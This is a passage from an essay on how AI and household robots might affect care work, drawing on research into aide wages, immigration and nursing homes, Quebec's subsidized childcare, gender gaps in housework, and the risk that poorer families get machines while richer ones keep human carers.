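Pay is the most obvious obstacle. The median aide earned $17.21 an hour in May 2025, or about $35,800 for a full-time year, roughly half of what the median full-time employee earns. Somebody who has lost a well-paid office job may not want to lift and wash people for that wage. Training also takes time, and a financial analyst can't become a nurse in a few weeks. Some people would be bad at care or hate it.

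Doubling the number of aides from 5.1 million to 10.2 million at today's wages would cost about $180 billion a year, or 0.6% of GDP. If they all earned the median full-time wage, the extra cost would be closer to $520 billion, or 1.7% of GDP. An economy that AI had made much richer could afford this easily. But many of the people who most need care can't pay for it, so much of the money would have to come from taxes.

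Employers could also use AI to provide less attention. Software that writes a doctor's notes might free her evening, or her hospital might use the time to add another appointment to every hour. Richmond and Chatterji suggest that governments and insurers set staffing standards, pay for good results instead of the number of visits, and require employers to pass some of the savings on in wages. These measures seem essential to the plan, because a hospital paid by the visit has little reason to make visits longer.

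### Signs of a shortage now

Care is already one of the few parts of the American job market still growing. Over the year to July 2026, health care added an average of 36,000 jobs a month and social assistance about 15,000. Yet the price of home health care rose by 7.9% in a year, nearly twice as fast as overall prices, according to the National Partnership for Women & Families. Childcare prices also kept rising while the number of childcare jobs fell.

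Rising childcare prices and falling employment in the sector fit better with a shortage of staff at wages families can afford than with parents wanting less childcare. If parents wanted less, we would expect prices to fall too. The evidence is indirect, since neither figure measures unfilled jobs, and it comes from a group that campaigns for more public spending on care.

AI could end the shortage in two ways. Higher pay could draw people into care from jobs they would otherwise have kept, or so many people could lose other jobs that care work at $17.21 an hour began to look attractive. Families would find an aide more easily either way, but in the second case the aides would have taken the job because they had no choice, and many would leave as soon as something better came up.

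### What cheaper human help did

Immigration can make household help cheaper, so its effects give some idea of what cheap machines might do. In *Low-Skilled Immigration and the Labor Supply of Highly Skilled Women* (2011), the economists Patricia Cortés and José Tessada compared American cities that received different numbers of low-skilled immigrants, many of whom work as cleaners, gardeners and childminders. Immigrants tend to go where jobs are plentiful, which could itself affect how much other people work. Cortés and Tessada therefore predicted each city's arrivals from where earlier immigrants from the same countries had settled.

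"Low-Skilled Immigration and the Labor Supply of Highly Skilled Women" found that immigration between 1980 and 2000 led women in the top quarter of earners to do about 20 minutes more paid work a week. These women also did less housework and spent more on housekeeping. The effect on lower-earning women was much smaller.

A robot that did housework might have a similar effect, and a larger one if it were much cheaper than a cleaner. But the first people to benefit would be highly paid, and they would spend some of the time they gained at work. If AI also reduced the demand for their professional skills, they would have less opportunity to do extra work and might give more of the time to their families.

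Immigration also affects care directly. In *Immigration, the Long-Term Care Workforce, and Elder Outcomes in the U.S.* (2023), David Grabowski, Jonathan Gruber and Brian McGarry used a similar method to study nursing homes. Where more immigrants arrived, nursing homes had more staff and their residents did better, especially those on short stays. The reverse happened in Denmark, where nursing homes lost nurses to parental leave and more residents died.

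Together, the two studies are strong evidence that extra workers improve the care of frail people. Machines could plausibly bring some of the same benefit if they gave nurses more time with residents, but probably not if homes used them to employ fewer nurses.

### Subsidized childcare in Quebec

In 1997 Quebec began offering childcare for five Canadian dollars a day, and by 2000 the offer covered all children under five. In *Universal Child Care, Maternal Labor Supply, and Family Well-Being* (2008), Michael Baker, Jonathan Gruber and Kevin Milligan compared families in Quebec with families in the rest of Canada, before and after the change. They estimated that the share of young children in childcare rose by about 14 percentage points, and the share of mothers in two-parent families who had a job by 7.7 points. Many families evidently used the new places without the mother taking a new job.

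The effects on children were worse than the program's supporters had hoped. Parents reported more aggression and illness in their children, and poorer motor and social skills. They also reported harsher, less consistent parenting and worse relationships with their partners. In a later paper, the same economists found that some of the behavioral harm lasted into the teenage years.

Other researchers dispute how far this counts against childcare in general. Quebec expanded its program quickly, and many of the new places were of mediocre quality. Michael Kottelenberg and Steven Lehrer found that the effects varied widely between children, and that some from disadvantaged homes benefited. Bad care can harm a child when it replaces a parent's attention, even if the same care would help a child who gets little attention at home.

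Parents in Quebec took up cheap childcare within a few years, but researchers needed much longer to learn how it affected the children. That delay is the most worrying part of this history for machines, because a cheap childcare robot could spread just as fast. Quebec also gives a reason to doubt that relief from childcare always makes parents calmer, since many mothers used the time for paid work and came home tired. Parents whose paid work took fewer hours would be in a better position.

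### Women and men

Women in the United States do 48 minutes more household work a day than men, and 16 minutes more active care. Machines that halved everyone's household work would reduce the household work gap to 24 minutes and leave the care gap unchanged. Women would gain more time than men because they do more of the work now. Some would use it to earn money. Hertog and colleagues estimated in a simulation, reported in The Conversation, that household automation might allow another 5.8% of women in Britain and 9.3% in Japan to take jobs.

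Shorter working hours don't have the same built-in advantage for women. In France, women on the 39-hour week did an hour more housework than men on weekdays, while on the 35-hour week the difference was only 45 minutes. But at weekends the gap was larger among people on the shorter week, because the men had moved chores such as shopping to weekdays and did less cleaning. Women used their extra time to feed children and help with homework, while men spent theirs on the garden. If AI shortened everyone's working week, women might well do most of the additional care.

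### Who would get people and who would get machines

An aide who comes for 20 hours a week costs $344 in wages alone, which is half the income of a family living on one aide's full-time wage. At the price people in the Wuhan company's survey found acceptable, a robot would cost $28 to $57 a week, or 4–8% of that family's income. No robot can yet do an aide's job at that price, but if one could, poorer families would have a strong reason to choose it, whatever they thought of it.

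In the early years, rich families would probably have more household robots than poor families, because the best robots would be expensive. The Conversation points out that in most countries people on low incomes already do more housework than people on high incomes, so expensive robots would widen the gap in free time. Later, as robots became cheaper and human help did not, poor families might have only robots, while rich families could have both robots and human help.

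It would be no great injustice if richer families kept housekeepers while poorer ones had robots to do the laundry, since a poor family with such a robot is better off than one without. It would be much more serious if wealthy old people had nurses who knew them well while everyone else had a talking screen and a sensor on the bed. Richmond and Chatterji fear a similar divide if a narrow group of owners takes most of the gains from AI, in which a few people would have private doctors and made-to-order care and the rest would have poor basic services.

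Public programs could keep machines from replacing human care by paying for a minimum number of hours of it and treating machines as an addition. But they would face constant pressure to cut those hours, because each hour replaced by a machine would save money immediately, while the harm to lonely people would not show up in any budget.

The problem is harder between countries. Most care has to happen where the person is, so wealth from AI in the United States wouldn't provide a nurse for a village clinic in another country unless someone paid for her. Rich countries could also use their new wealth to recruit more carers from abroad, and some of those carers would leave their own children and parents behind.
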